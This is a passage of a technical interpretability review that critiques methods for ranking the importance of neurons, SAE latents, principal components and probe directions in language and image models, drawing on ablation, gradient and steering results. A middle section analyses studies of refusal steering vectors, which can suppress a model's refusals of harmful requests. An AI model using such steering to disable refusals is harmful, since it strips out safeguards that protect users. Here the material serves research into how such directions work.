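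Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, using four image classifiers, including AlexNet and ResNet101. They ablated groups of neurons and found that the damage was only weakly related to the neurons' importance according to linear probes. Combining the neurons' selectivity for a class with their average activation predicted the damage better. This fits the formula for an ablation effect, gᵢdᵢ. Setting a neuron to zero displaces it by its whole activation, so the displacement is usually small for a neuron that is rarely active, even if it is highly selective.

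The networks in that study are old, but Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured the same gap in language models in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers usually find the latents behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs, then steer or ablate those latents to change the behaviour.

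Guo and colleagues studied GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming a country's capital, giving antonyms and adding numbers. For each latent, they regressed the log-probability of the right answer on the latent's score, which is how far the activations at the final token lie along the latent's direction. The regression coefficient predicts how much the log-probability should change if the activations move one unit in that direction. They then moved the activations by a small amount and measured the actual change.

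For the latents with the largest coefficients, the median coefficient was about 130 times the real effect in GPT-2 and 400 times in Gemma 2 9B. The other two models fell in between. But the gradient matched the median effect of these small steps to within about 0.1%.

Some of this gap may come from choosing latents by their coefficients. A regression coefficient is a covariance divided by a variance, so a latent whose score barely varies can get a huge coefficient by chance. But when Guo and colleagues selected latents with a different statistical method, the coefficients were still about 20 to 35 times as large as the effects they calculated from gradients.

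The coefficients were also poor predictors of sign. When Guo and colleagues ablated one latent at a time, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the coefficient. The coefficient's scores are low partly because predictions of zero count as mistakes, and these are common because the regression used only the final token, while many latents are active only on earlier ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, near-zero predictions were much rarer but the coefficient was still right in only 35% of cases. This suggests that it often predicts the wrong direction too, although that model contributed only 23 latent-task pairs.

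A coefficient can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value, and the network's output depends only on the second. A regression on the first coordinate gives a coefficient of 1, because the output rises by one whenever the first coordinate does. But changing only the first coordinate doesn't change the output. Guo and colleagues call this part of the gap the omitted-variable term. They prove that the gap is the sum of this term and two others. One arises when the output doesn't follow a straight line across prompts, and the other when the size of an ablation and the network's sensitivity to it vary together.

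They also prove a more general result, which applies to L2 shares. Suppose that the recorded activations of neurons A and B vary only along the component (0.8, 0.6), and that the output is the component's score, 0.8a + 0.6b, where a and b are the two activations minus their means. Now consider a different network whose output is

0.8a + 0.6b + c(0.6a − 0.8b)

for some constant c. The part in brackets is zero on every recorded input, so the two networks give identical outputs on all of the data, and the L2 shares are still 64% and 36%. But the gradient with respect to A is now 0.8 + 0.6c. With c = −2 it is −0.4, so raising A lowers the output instead of raising it. No statistic that uses only the recorded activations and outputs can tell these two networks apart, whether it is a correlation, a probe coefficient or a squared loading.

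Real activations vary in more than one direction, but Guo and colleagues compared prompts within small groups that had the same task, answer and length. Each group had at most eleven prompts, so its activations could vary in at most ten directions. For the median steering intervention, nearly all of the movement was in directions where the recorded data didn't vary at all. A much larger dataset would cover more directions, but calculating the gradient is easier because the network itself is available.

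Coefficients also don't seem to put latents in the right order by effect. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked which scores gave first place to the latent with the largest steering effect. The gradient did so in 16, the statistical method in 3 and coefficient size in 1. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes a sentence about the language spoken in Turkey. Ablating the latent that the statistical method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Removing the top-ranked latent had less effect even though it changed the activations four times as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it only illustrates what can happen.

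The gradient also has limits. When they moved the activations by as much as each latent's highest recorded activation, the gradient still nearly always gave the right sign. At five times that distance, its estimate was off by more than half of the real effect for most latents. For choosing groups of up to ten latents to ablate, the gradient worked better than the coefficients in every combination of model and task, but slightly worse on average than the statistical method in Gemma 2 2B.

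### The coordinates of a refusal direction

Researchers can test squared length more directly with steering vectors by keeping some entries of the vector, setting the rest to zero and measuring how much of the effect remains. The two studies of refusal steering mentioned earlier did this with coordinates of the residual stream, so their results are not about neurons.

Siu and colleagues took the refusal direction to be the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They kept the fewest coordinates that held 95% of its squared length. In four models this took 51% to 54% of the coordinates, and steering with only these gave 97% to 101% of the effect of steering with the full direction. They conclude that the refusal direction is sparse, meaning that a limited set of coordinates carries it. They take this to suggest that the axes of the residual stream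 are special for refusal, and write that an arbitrary direction would not generally have this property.

We can check that last claim. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has entries that look like independent draws from a normal distribution. If we keep only the entries whose absolute value is above a cut-off t, measured in standard deviations, we keep a fraction

q = 2(1 − Φ(t))

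of the entries, and these hold a fraction

q + 2tφ(t)

of the squared length, where φ is the normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. With t = 0.593, q is 55.3% and the fraction of squared length is 95%. So a random direction also has about 95% of its squared length in the largest 55% of its coordinates. The refusal directions need only one to four percentage points fewer.

This is not surprising, since Siu and colleagues plotted the entries and describe their distribution as roughly Gaussian with heavy tails. The tails consist of between one and eight unusually large coordinates, depending on the model. These outliers make the direction only slightly more concentrated than a random one.

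It also isn't surprising that steering still works. The cosine of the angle between the shortened vector and the original is the square root of 0.95, or about 0.97, so the two vectors are only 13 degrees apart. Any vector that close to the original would probably have a similar effect, even if the effect of each coordinate had little to do with its size.

In two of the models, the shortened vector did slightly better than the full one. The larger gain, in Gemma 2 2B, was about seven of the 512 test prompts, which could be due to chance. The gains are therefore weak evidence for Siu and colleagues' suggestion that the small coordinates add noise.

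They offer two arguments for squared length as a criterion. One is that each entry is the difference between a coordinate's averages on harmful and harmless prompts, so the largest entries belong to the coordinates that best separate the two. But how well a coordinate separates them also depends on how much it varies within each set of prompts. A coordinate whose averages differ by 2, with a standard deviation of 10 within each set, separates the sets much less well than one whose averages differ by 1, with a standard deviation of 1.

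The other argument is that a coordinate's contribution to the score along the direction is proportional to its squared entry. This is true of the score, but the same proportionality holds for the model's behaviour only under the condition for equality from the previous section.

Siu and colleagues also steered with only the smallest coordinates, which made up 46% to 49% of all coordinates and produced 1% to 14% of the full effect. They take this as evidence that the large coordinates have a real function, because the two sets contain similar numbers of coordinates. But the small coordinates are the ones left after removing the largest, so they hold only 5% of the vector's squared length, whereas a random half would hold about 50%. The test shows that a very short piece of the vector has little effect, which we would expect whether or not the axes are special.

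Their main evidence about the axes comes from rotating the refusal direction at random, keeping the same number of its largest coordinates as before, and steering with the result. The effect fell from about 100% to between 1% and 11%. They conclude that the sparsity depends on the network's own axes.

Siu and colleagues rotated the direction but not the activations. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a randomly rotated direction is almost perpendicular to the original, so it is no longer a refusal direction. In two dimensions, for example, rotating (0.8, 0.6) by a quarter turn gives (−0.6, 0.8), and a network that responds only to the original direction would not respond to the rotated one. They don't report the effect of the complete rotated direction. If it is also close to zero, as seems very likely, then the rotation destroyed the effect and the test doesn't show which coordinates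 matter.

A better test would rotate the activations as well. An equivalent and simpler method is to choose a random set of perpendicular axes, write the original refusal direction in terms of them, set the small entries to zero and convert the result back to the usual coordinates. Keeping 95% of the squared length would take about 55% of the new axes, and the shortened vector would again be 13 degrees from the original. If steering still worked, the network's own axes would not be special in the way Siu and colleagues suggest.

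They justify the rotation test by saying that if any set of coordinates of the right size were enough, the rotated directions should also work. A more direct check is to keep the original direction and choose the coordinates at random. Cheng and colleagues did this with steering vectors for refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They also chose coordinates by the size of the entry, by gradient and by estimated effect (the gradient multiplied by the entry), keeping the same number each time to make the methods comparable.

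The steering vectors kept most of their effect until about 40% of the coordinates had been removed, even when the coordinates were selected at random, which is surprising. With selection by size, they kept most of it until about 80% had been removed. With the two causal scores, the figure was about 85% in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama.

Squared length explains much of the difference between random selection and selection by size. A random 60% of the coordinates holds about 60% of the squared length, and the largest 20% hold about 65% if the entries are normally distributed. So the two methods start to fail at about the same share of squared length, although random selection has kept three times as many coordinates.

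The individual results for Gemma's difference-in-means vector, which is the same kind of vector that Siu and colleagues used, show this in more detail. Cheng and colleagues measured how often the vector made the model refuse harmless requests. The complete vector did so every time, and without steering the model refused 1% of them. The squared lengths in this table are calculated for normally distributed entries, not measured:

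| Coordinates kept | How chosen | Squared length kept | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | At random | 67% | 99% |
| 16% | Largest | 58% | 97.5% |
| 47% | At random | 47% | 97% |
| 5% | Largest | 28% | 52% |
| 16% | At random | 16% | 12.5% |
| 2% | Largest | 15% | 12.5% |
| 5% | At random | 5% | 12.5% |

The effect falls as the squared length falls, and it seems to matter little whether that length comes from a few large coordinates or many average ones. For instance, the largest 2% of coordinates and a random 16% hold about the same squared length and have the same effect. This supports Siu and colleagues' use of squared length as a rough measure of how much of a vector remains.

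The other vectors mostly follow the same pattern. The clear exception is a Gemma vector that Cheng and colleagues trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Keeping a random 19% of its coordinates made the model refuse 98.5% of harmless requests, while keeping its largest 6%, which would hold about 30% of the squared length, made it refuse only 66%. Setting coordinates to zero also shortens a vector, so some of the losses in all of these tests may come from weaker steering. Scaling up the remaining coordinates might have reduced those losses.

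When Cheng and colleagues used 5% of the coordinates of the difference-in-means vector, Gemma refused 93% of harmless requests if they chose the coordinates by estimated effect, 93.5% if they chose by gradient, and 52% if they chose by size. The largest coordinates hold at least as much squared length as any other set of the same number, so the coordinates chosen by either causal score had a much greater effect with no more squared length. This is the clearest evidence from the two studies that coordinates with larger squared entries don't always have larger effects in a real model.

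However, for the Gemma vector trained on preferred and rejected answers, keeping the largest 19% of the coordinates worked slightly better on harmful prompts than selecting coordinates by either causal score. The causal scores have the greatest advantage when very few coordinates are kept, which fits the earlier calculation about rankings. Keeping half of the coordinates retains most of the important ones under either method, but when only a few are kept, ranking by size can easily leave out one with a moderate entry and a large gradient.

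Cheng and colleagues produced steering vectors with three different methods and found that the coordinates with the largest gradients overlapped far more than chance would predict. They suggest that the methods converge on a shared set of important dimensions. That may be true, but the gradient mainly reflects the network rather than the vector. They added all of a model's vectors at the same layer, so the network's sensitivity to each coordinate would be similar for all three methods, and the coordinates with the largest gradients would overlap even if the vectors had little in common.

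Which coordinates matter also depends on the output being measured. In Llama 3.2 3B, Cheng and colleagues kept 9 of the 3,072 coordinates of the difference-in-means vector, chosen by gradient. Steering with these 9 stopped the model from refusing harmful requests 83% of the time, compared with 87% for the complete vector. But when they used the same 9 coordinates to make the model refuse harmless requests, it refused fewer than 5% of them, compared with 97% for the complete vector.

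## Do the components with the most variance matter most?

Researchers usually begin by making top-k neuron lists for the components with the most variance. If the output depends mainly on other components, even perfectly ranked lists for the high-variance ones would contain the wrong neurons.

### Variance times sensitivity

Salfati's formula, which multiplies a direction's variance by the output's sensitivity to it, has an exact version for a linear output measure m. Call the components u₁, u₂ and so on, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. If g is the gradient of m, a movement of one unit along u₁ changes m by g·u₁. The scores on different components are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of m add up without any covariance terms:

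var(m) = λ₁(g·u₁)² + λ₂(g·u₂)² + …

The sensitivity g·u appears squared because variance is in squared units.

In the two-neuron example, the first component (0.8, 0.6) has a variance of 26 and the second, (0.6, −0.8), has a variance of 1. With the gradient (0.1, 1.0), the output is slightly more sensitive to the second component (0.74 against 0.68 in absolute value). But the first component contributes 12.0 of the 12.6 units of output variance, or 96%. The second component would contribute more only if the output were more than √26 (about 5.1) times as sensitive to it as to the first. This happens with the gradient (0.6, −0.8), where the first component contributes nothing.

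Salfati's noise test on GPT-2 found that components have roughly equal sensitivities. If every component has the same sensitivity, his formula makes importance proportional to variance, and therefore just as concentrated. After block 3 of GPT-2, two components hold 90% of the variance, so they should also have 90% of the importance. Salfati's conclusion that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard therefore doesn't follow from his formula.

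### Keeping only the leading components

Another of Salfati's experiments suggests that they don't. He projected GPT-2's residual stream onto its leading components, which removes all movement along the others, and measured perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A value of 47 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens. The last column of this table converts his figures back to loss:

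| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 |
| 768 (unmodified) | 100% | 47 | 0 |

The 512 components missing from the third row hold only a thousandth of the variance, but losing them tripled the perplexity.

These figures come from projecting blocks 3 to 8 together, so we can't tell from them how much damage one projection would do. Each projection after the first acts on a stream that earlier projections have already damaged, and later blocks receive inputs unlike those they had in training. Salfati himself saw this kind of build-up when he replaced whole blocks with linear approximations. After five replacements in a row, perplexity had risen by 151, and the fit of the approximations (R²) had dropped from 0.94 to 0.60.

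The experiment shows that the leading 256 components are not enough to run the model, but this doesn't mean they are unimportant. Ranking components would require a comparison the experiment lacks, which is whether the model does better after losing the leading 256 than after losing 256 others.

### Massive activations

Massive activations are another problem for the percentages in the table. These are extremely large values that transformers often have in a few coordinates of the residual stream, on only a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* attributes them to early MLPs and connects them with attention sinks, which are tokens that attract much of the attention in later layers. The first token of a text is the usual example.

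A few such values can account for nearly all of the variance. Suppose one coordinate is 3,000 on one token in a hundred and 0 on the rest, while the other 767 coordinates have a variance of 4 each. The variance of the first coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000², or 89,100, and the variances of the others add up to 3,068. The first component then lies almost exactly along that one coordinate and has 97% of the variance, although the coordinate is 0 on 99% of the tokens. The coordinate's L2 share of the component is close to 100%, so a top-1 list would describe the component correctly but would only help us recognise a rare kind of token.

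In Pythia-160M, the first component accounts for 5% of the variance at the embedding, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 92.7% after layer 3. It stays above 87% until layer 8, and the final normalisation brings it down to about 6%. In untrained copies of the model it never accounts for more than about 5%, so the model acquires this component during training.

How much of this comes from the first token depends on the model. Rerunning PCA without that token lowers the first component's share from 97% to 4% in a middle layer of GPT-2, and from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%, presumably because other tokens have massive activations too.

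This makes Salfati's result less surprising. In the same middle layer of GPT-2, the first 65 components hold about 98% of the total variance but miss 54% of the variance outside the first component. A projection that keeps nearly all the total variance can therefore discard about half of what distinguishes ordinary tokens from one another. The same problem affects other scores based on total variance. For example, sparse autoencoders trained on Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

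Massive activations may also explain why Salfati's formula and his experiment disagree. Each block normalises a token's vector before using it, which roughly means dividing the vector by its length. A one-unit change therefore has about 30 times less effect on a vector of length 3,000 than on one of length 100. Salfati scaled his noise to 1% of each vector's length, so he measured sensitivity to relative changes, whereas variance is in absolute units. Multiplying that sensitivity by variance overstates the importance of components that vary mainly on a few tokens with very long vectors.

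*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares its results with an earlier finding about a related problem. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel showed that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine similarity between a language model's representations of words. If two unrelated words both have a value of 50 in one coordinate, and their 767 other coordinates have independent values with a variance of 1, their cosine similarity is about 0.77, almost all of it from the shared coordinate. Later interventions show that some outlier dimensions do matter, despite the title of Timkey and van Schijndel's paper, *All Bark and No Bite*. For example, the single weight whose removal halved Llama 7B's accuracy was the source of a massive activation.

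A small group of neurons can produce most of a high-variance component. In DINOv2, an image model, the first component accounts for 96% of the variance across image patches. Moving the output of 50 MLP neurons to an extra token cut this share to 4%, and moving the output of two cut it to 76%. A top-k list for the component wouldn't include these neurons, because the component is in the residual stream and the list contains that stream's coordinates.

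### Removing the first component

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also includes the comparison missing from Salfati's experiment. In a middle layer of eight models, it replaces the score on the first component with its average, and does the same for the second component and for random directions. This table gives the resulting increases in loss, in nats:

| Model | Variance in first component | First component removed | First component set to its average at each position | Second component removed | Random direction removed |
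|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-160M | 93% | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 96% | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 2.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 5.87 | 1.86 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78% | 0.18 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 0.33 | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.00 |

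Removing the first component does the most damage in all eight models, usually by a wide margin. This is strong evidence that high-variance components can matter. But the damage doesn't closely follow the share of variance. Llama loses nine times as much as Pythia-160M, although its first component has a similar share of the variance. In both Gemma models, removing the second component slightly improves the predictions.

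The fourth column helps to explain what the first component does. This version uses a separate average for each position in the text, rather than one for all tokens, so the first token keeps its usual extreme value. The damage almost disappears in GPT-2, Llama and both Gemma models. These models depend on the component having roughly the right value at each position, but hardly depend on how it varies between texts. A researcher who looked for a topic or an emotion in it would probably find nothing.

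The first component of Qwen's activations has 99.9% of the variance and is essential to the model, but it contains almost no information about what a text says. On four tasks that involved classifying a text's sentiment, topic or emotion, classifiers trained on all the activations averaged 86.2% accuracy. With the first component removed, they averaged 86.3%. Classifiers that used only the first component averaged 38.7%, when random guessing would get about 35%.

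The effect also depends on where in the network the component is removed. Removing the same direction from the output of Llama's second MLP raised the loss from 2.6 to 10.9. Restoring the component at the middle layer only lowered the loss to 10.8, so the layers in between must already have depended on it. In GPT-2, removing the component from the output of either of the two early MLPs that write most strongly along it barely changed the loss.

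A component can also matter for the overall loss but be useless for changing a particular behaviour. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* ranked the latents of sparse autoencoders by how much removing each one raised the loss. In the models with the most dominant first components, most of the top 50 latents helped to reconstruct that component. The experimenters then picked five of the 50 and edited them to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen 2.5 7B. After they excluded latents that overlapped with the first component, the success rates rose to 9%, 32% and 4%. These rates are still low, but the excluded latents had clearly been displacing more useful ones from the top 50.

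### Components compared with neurons

The strongest case for high-variance components comes from image models. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared these components with individual neurons in AlexNet. They report that high-variance components strongly affect the network's function, and that the most important components explain that function more completely than the most important neurons do on two quantitative measures. People in a user study also found the components significantly easier to interpret.

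AlexNet has no residual stream and doesn't process text, so the problem of an extreme first token doesn't arise. The result is a good reason not to dismiss variance on the basis of language models alone. However, it compares components with neurons, and no set of k neurons can have more variance than the first k components. In the two-neuron example, removing the first component eliminates 26 of the 27 units of variance, while removing neuron A eliminates only 17. Removing the first components therefore moves the activations further on average than removing the same number of neurons, and we would expect it to do more damage even if the network were equally sensitive to every direction.

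Earlier work by Dey and colleagues on tuning dimensions shows that leading components can also miss something important. They built 28 artificial edge-detecting filters that differ in frequency, angle and phase, so they knew which properties the components should recover. PCA recovered frequency and phase but not angle, whether they kept three components or six. Independent component analysis, a related method that doesn't require the directions to be orthogonal, recovered all three. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed angle because of its orthogonality requirement. They judged success by looking at generated pictures, so there are no scores to compare.

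Some of Salfati's results also suggest that high-variance directions matter. In Mistral 7B, the directions that best predict the final block's output barely overlap with the high-variance ones, but their R² was only 23% higher than that of the same number of high-variance directions. If variance were unrelated to what later blocks compute, the gap should have been much larger.

### Probes and low-variance directions

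Choosing directions by how well they predict something can lead to the opposite problem. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that use linear regression to predict a number from the activations. The weight that such a probe gives to a principal component is

w = c / (λ + ρ/n)

where c is the covariance between the component's score and the number, λ is the component's variance, n is the number of examples, and ρ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. An unregularised probe has ρ = 0, so it divides the covariance by the variance alone.

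As with Guo and colleagues' coefficients, this causes trouble when the variance is tiny. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, an unrelated component's chance covariance with it is typically about √(λ/n), which gives a weight of about 1/√(λn). With 8,000 examples, an unrelated component gets a weight of about 0.001 if its variance is 100 and about 1.1 if its variance is 0.0001. The square of the second weight is a million times that of the first. Setting ρ to 10,000 hardly changes the first weight but cuts the second to about 0.0001.

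Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, using 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. Their intervention took the activation for one person and replaced its value along the probe's direction with another person's value. If the model uses that direction, its prediction should move towards the second person's decade of birth. For comparison, they also trained a direction to make these swaps work as well as possible:

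| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 |
| Regularised probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

The unregularised probe predicts the birth year most accurately, but swapping values along its direction gives an error of 13.7, the same as making no swap. The regularised probe's direction is within 26 degrees of the direction trained on swaps, while the unregularised probe's is nearly perpendicular to it, at 85 degrees.

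Testing a probe on new data can expose this problem, but not always. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the Llama data, the unregularised probe's error on the new examples was 0.38, worse than the regularised probe's 0.28. They also studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, where the unregularised probe predicted held-out sequences about ten times better than the regularised one, yet steering with it did almost nothing. In the version fitted to every possible sequence of up to eight tokens, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had 91.5% of the probe's squared weight, so a top-1 list for this probe would name a component that barely varies.

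High variance doesn't make a component important. The regularised probe gives little weight to the leading component in the Llama data, even though that component's variance is 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the probe. As regularisation gets stronger, the weights become proportional to the covariances c, not the variances. This limit is the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommended for brain recordings. The best results on Llama came from an intermediate strength, between the unregularised filter and the pattern.

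This evidence is limited because Emneby and colleagues tested only one language model, Llama 2 7B, and chose the regularisation strength by its intervention results. Even the best direction only halved the error. The swaps also moved the activations by different amounts. The standard deviation across people is about 0.14 units along the unregularised probe and about 2.9 along the direction trained on swaps, so swaps along the unregularised probe are roughly 20 times smaller. The test shows that the model doesn't use the natural variation along the unregularised probe, but a larger push in the same direction might still have an effect.

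For these reasons, a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about what a network uses. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a successful probe near the bottom of a scale of claims about a feature. Claims near the top require an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

### Variance as an upper limit

The formula for output variance explains much of this. The output's sensitivity to a component, g·u, can't be larger than the length of g, so the component contributes at most λ|g|² to the output variance. A component with little variance therefore can't contribute much on its own, however sensitive the output is to it. Higher variance raises this limit, but the component can still contribute anything from nothing up to the limit.

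This limit applies to one component at a time and assumes a constant gradient. Hundreds of low-variance components can still matter together, as they seem to in GPT-2. Normalisation makes the gradient larger on ordinary tokens than on those with massive activations, so a limit calculated from an average gradient can be too low for most of the text. Running PCA without the tokens that have massive activations should better show which components could matter on the other tokens.

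Steering has no such limit, because the researcher decides how far to move the activations. Adding ten units along a component with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves them by 100 standard deviations, far beyond anything in the data. The component's variance does not predict how the network will respond to such a change. Variance is therefore a better guide to which components an ablation could disturb than to which would make good steering vectors.

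## Why can removing one neuron misstate what it does?

Researchers usually check a neuron with a large L2 share by ablating it. The result depends partly on the value that replaces the activation and on how the rest of the network responds. Researchers may therefore be wrong to conclude that the neuron does nothing if the output hardly changes, or that it carries whatever the component seems to represent if the output changes a lot.

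### The replacement value

The simplest way to remove a neuron is to set its activation to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a network. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the activation carried to later layers. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the input like a different one or put the model in a state that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of importance should count only deletion.

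Optimal ablation uses gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage on average when it replaces the neuron's activation. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP block and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact model. The last column of this table compares each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the activation from the same sentence with different names:

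| Replacement | Damage to the median component, relative to optimal ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 times | 0.59 |
| Value from another prompt | 5.6 times | 0.83 |
| Mean | 3.0 times | 0.83 |
| Optimal constant | 1 | 0.91 |

The median component looks nine times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation, although both remove everything it carried about the sentence.

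The damage from replacing a neuron's value can't depend on squared displacement alone. If it did, the mean would be the best constant replacement, but it does three times as much damage as the optimal constant. Values from other prompts do nearly twice as much damage as the mean, which is close to the factor of two that squared displacement would predict, because the average squared displacement is σ² for the mean and 2σ² for an independent draw.

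These figures come from whole heads and MLP blocks in a model from 2019. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found an even larger disagreement for neurons in a newer model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model answered ten two-choice questions about capital cities, and Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons by their measured and estimated effects. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin (the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's) by 27%, but replacing their activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed it. Zeroing 12 random neurons also barely changed the margin.

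Removing one of these neurons can misstate what it does because its activation is almost the same on every question. The activations have a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation between questions of 0.12, so zeroing a neuron changes its activation about 21 times as much as swapping in a value from another question. By the first-order formula, a 27% effect from zeroing would shrink to about 1% with swapping. The model's answer depends on the nearly constant signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about Paris or any other particular capital.

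PCA on the same questions would be consistent with the result of the swap, because it subtracts each neuron's mean. A neuron that hardly varies can have a large L2 share only in a component that hardly varies. A neuron can therefore have a small share and still have a large zero-ablation effect.

The replacement value can also determine whether an answer flips. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs cases like this one, where the output is the sum of two neurons and its sign gives the answer. Both neurons are at −0.5 on one input and at 1 on another, so the output on the first input is −1. Zeroing either neuron raises that output to −0.5, and the answer stays the same. Patching in either neuron's value from the second input raises it to 0.5, and the answer flips. The patch moves the neuron three times as far as zeroing does,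 which is enough to explain the difference, though Khemais attributes it to redundancy.

### Direct and total effects

The ablations described so far measure total effects. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define the total effect of a change as its effect on the output when everything downstream can respond. The direct effect is the change's effect on the output when we hold everything else at its original value. A neuron's direct effect on the logits therefore passes only through the residual stream to the unembedding matrix, which converts the final stream vector into logits.

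Researchers often use a neuron's direct effect on the logits to work out which tokens it promotes, but some neurons affect the output almost entirely indirectly. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, which have unusually large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. These neurons write almost exclusively to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of its residual stream.

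These neurons affect the output by making the stream vector longer. Suppose the vector has length 10 and leads to logits of 4 and 2 for two tokens. An entropy neuron adds 7.5 units at a right angle, in a direction with no effect on the logits, so the length becomes √(10² + 7.5²) = 12.5. The final normalisation then divides by a number 1.25 times as large, and the logits fall to 3.2 and 1.6. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of the first would fall from 88% to 83%. The tokens keep the same ranking, but the model becomes less confident.

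Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from changing the scale of the final normalisation. They replaced the neuron's activation with its mean, once letting the scale change (the total effect) and once holding it at its original value (the direct effect). They did this for six entropy neurons and 100 random ones in the last layer of GPT-2 small. The two effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but the difference was large for the entropy neurons, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

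Even fully ablating these neurons can fail to reveal their effect if the output measure is the top-ranked token, which rarely changes. Averaging the change in loss can also hide their effect. The entropy neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong, so these effects partly cancel. They avoid this by averaging absolute changes. On repeated text, preventing the same neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%.

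Researchers have found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as LLaMA 2 7B. These models all predate 2025, so it is less certain how common entropy neurons are in current models.

### Redundant neurons

Ablating a single neuron can also have no effect because another neuron does the same job. The simplest case is an OR gate. Let neurons A and B each be on (1) or off (0), and let a later neuron output 1 if at least one of them is on. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both are on. This is what happens on an input where A and B are both on:

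| Neurons removed | Output of the OR gate | Output of the AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In the OR gate, ablating either neuron alone has an effect of 0, but ablating both has an effect of 1, so anyone who tested the neurons one at a time would discard both. In the AND gate, ablating either neuron or both has an effect of 1, so adding up the single effects counts the same loss twice.

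Gradients don't solve the problem. We can write the OR gate as a + b − ab, where a and b are the activations of A and B. Its gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero whenever B is on.

Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, reports what may be a real example. He trained a language model with 125 million parameters in which some of the hidden units compute "A and B" or "A and not B" instead of the usual function. One unit in the first layer separates common function words and punctuation from content words. Removing it changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. But removing the function-versus-content direction from the layer's whole output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. Removing the direction for a unit that marks sentence boundaries raised the loss 228 times as much as removing a random one.

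Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so no single unit is necessary. This is plausible, but the ratio of 148 doesn't prove it. A random direction in 768 dimensions holds about 1/768 of the variance on average. If the function-versus-content direction held about a fifth of the variance, removing it would cause roughly 150 times as much squared displacement as removing a random one, which might explain the higher loss. It also isn't surprising that a single unit has a small effect when the layer has thousands.

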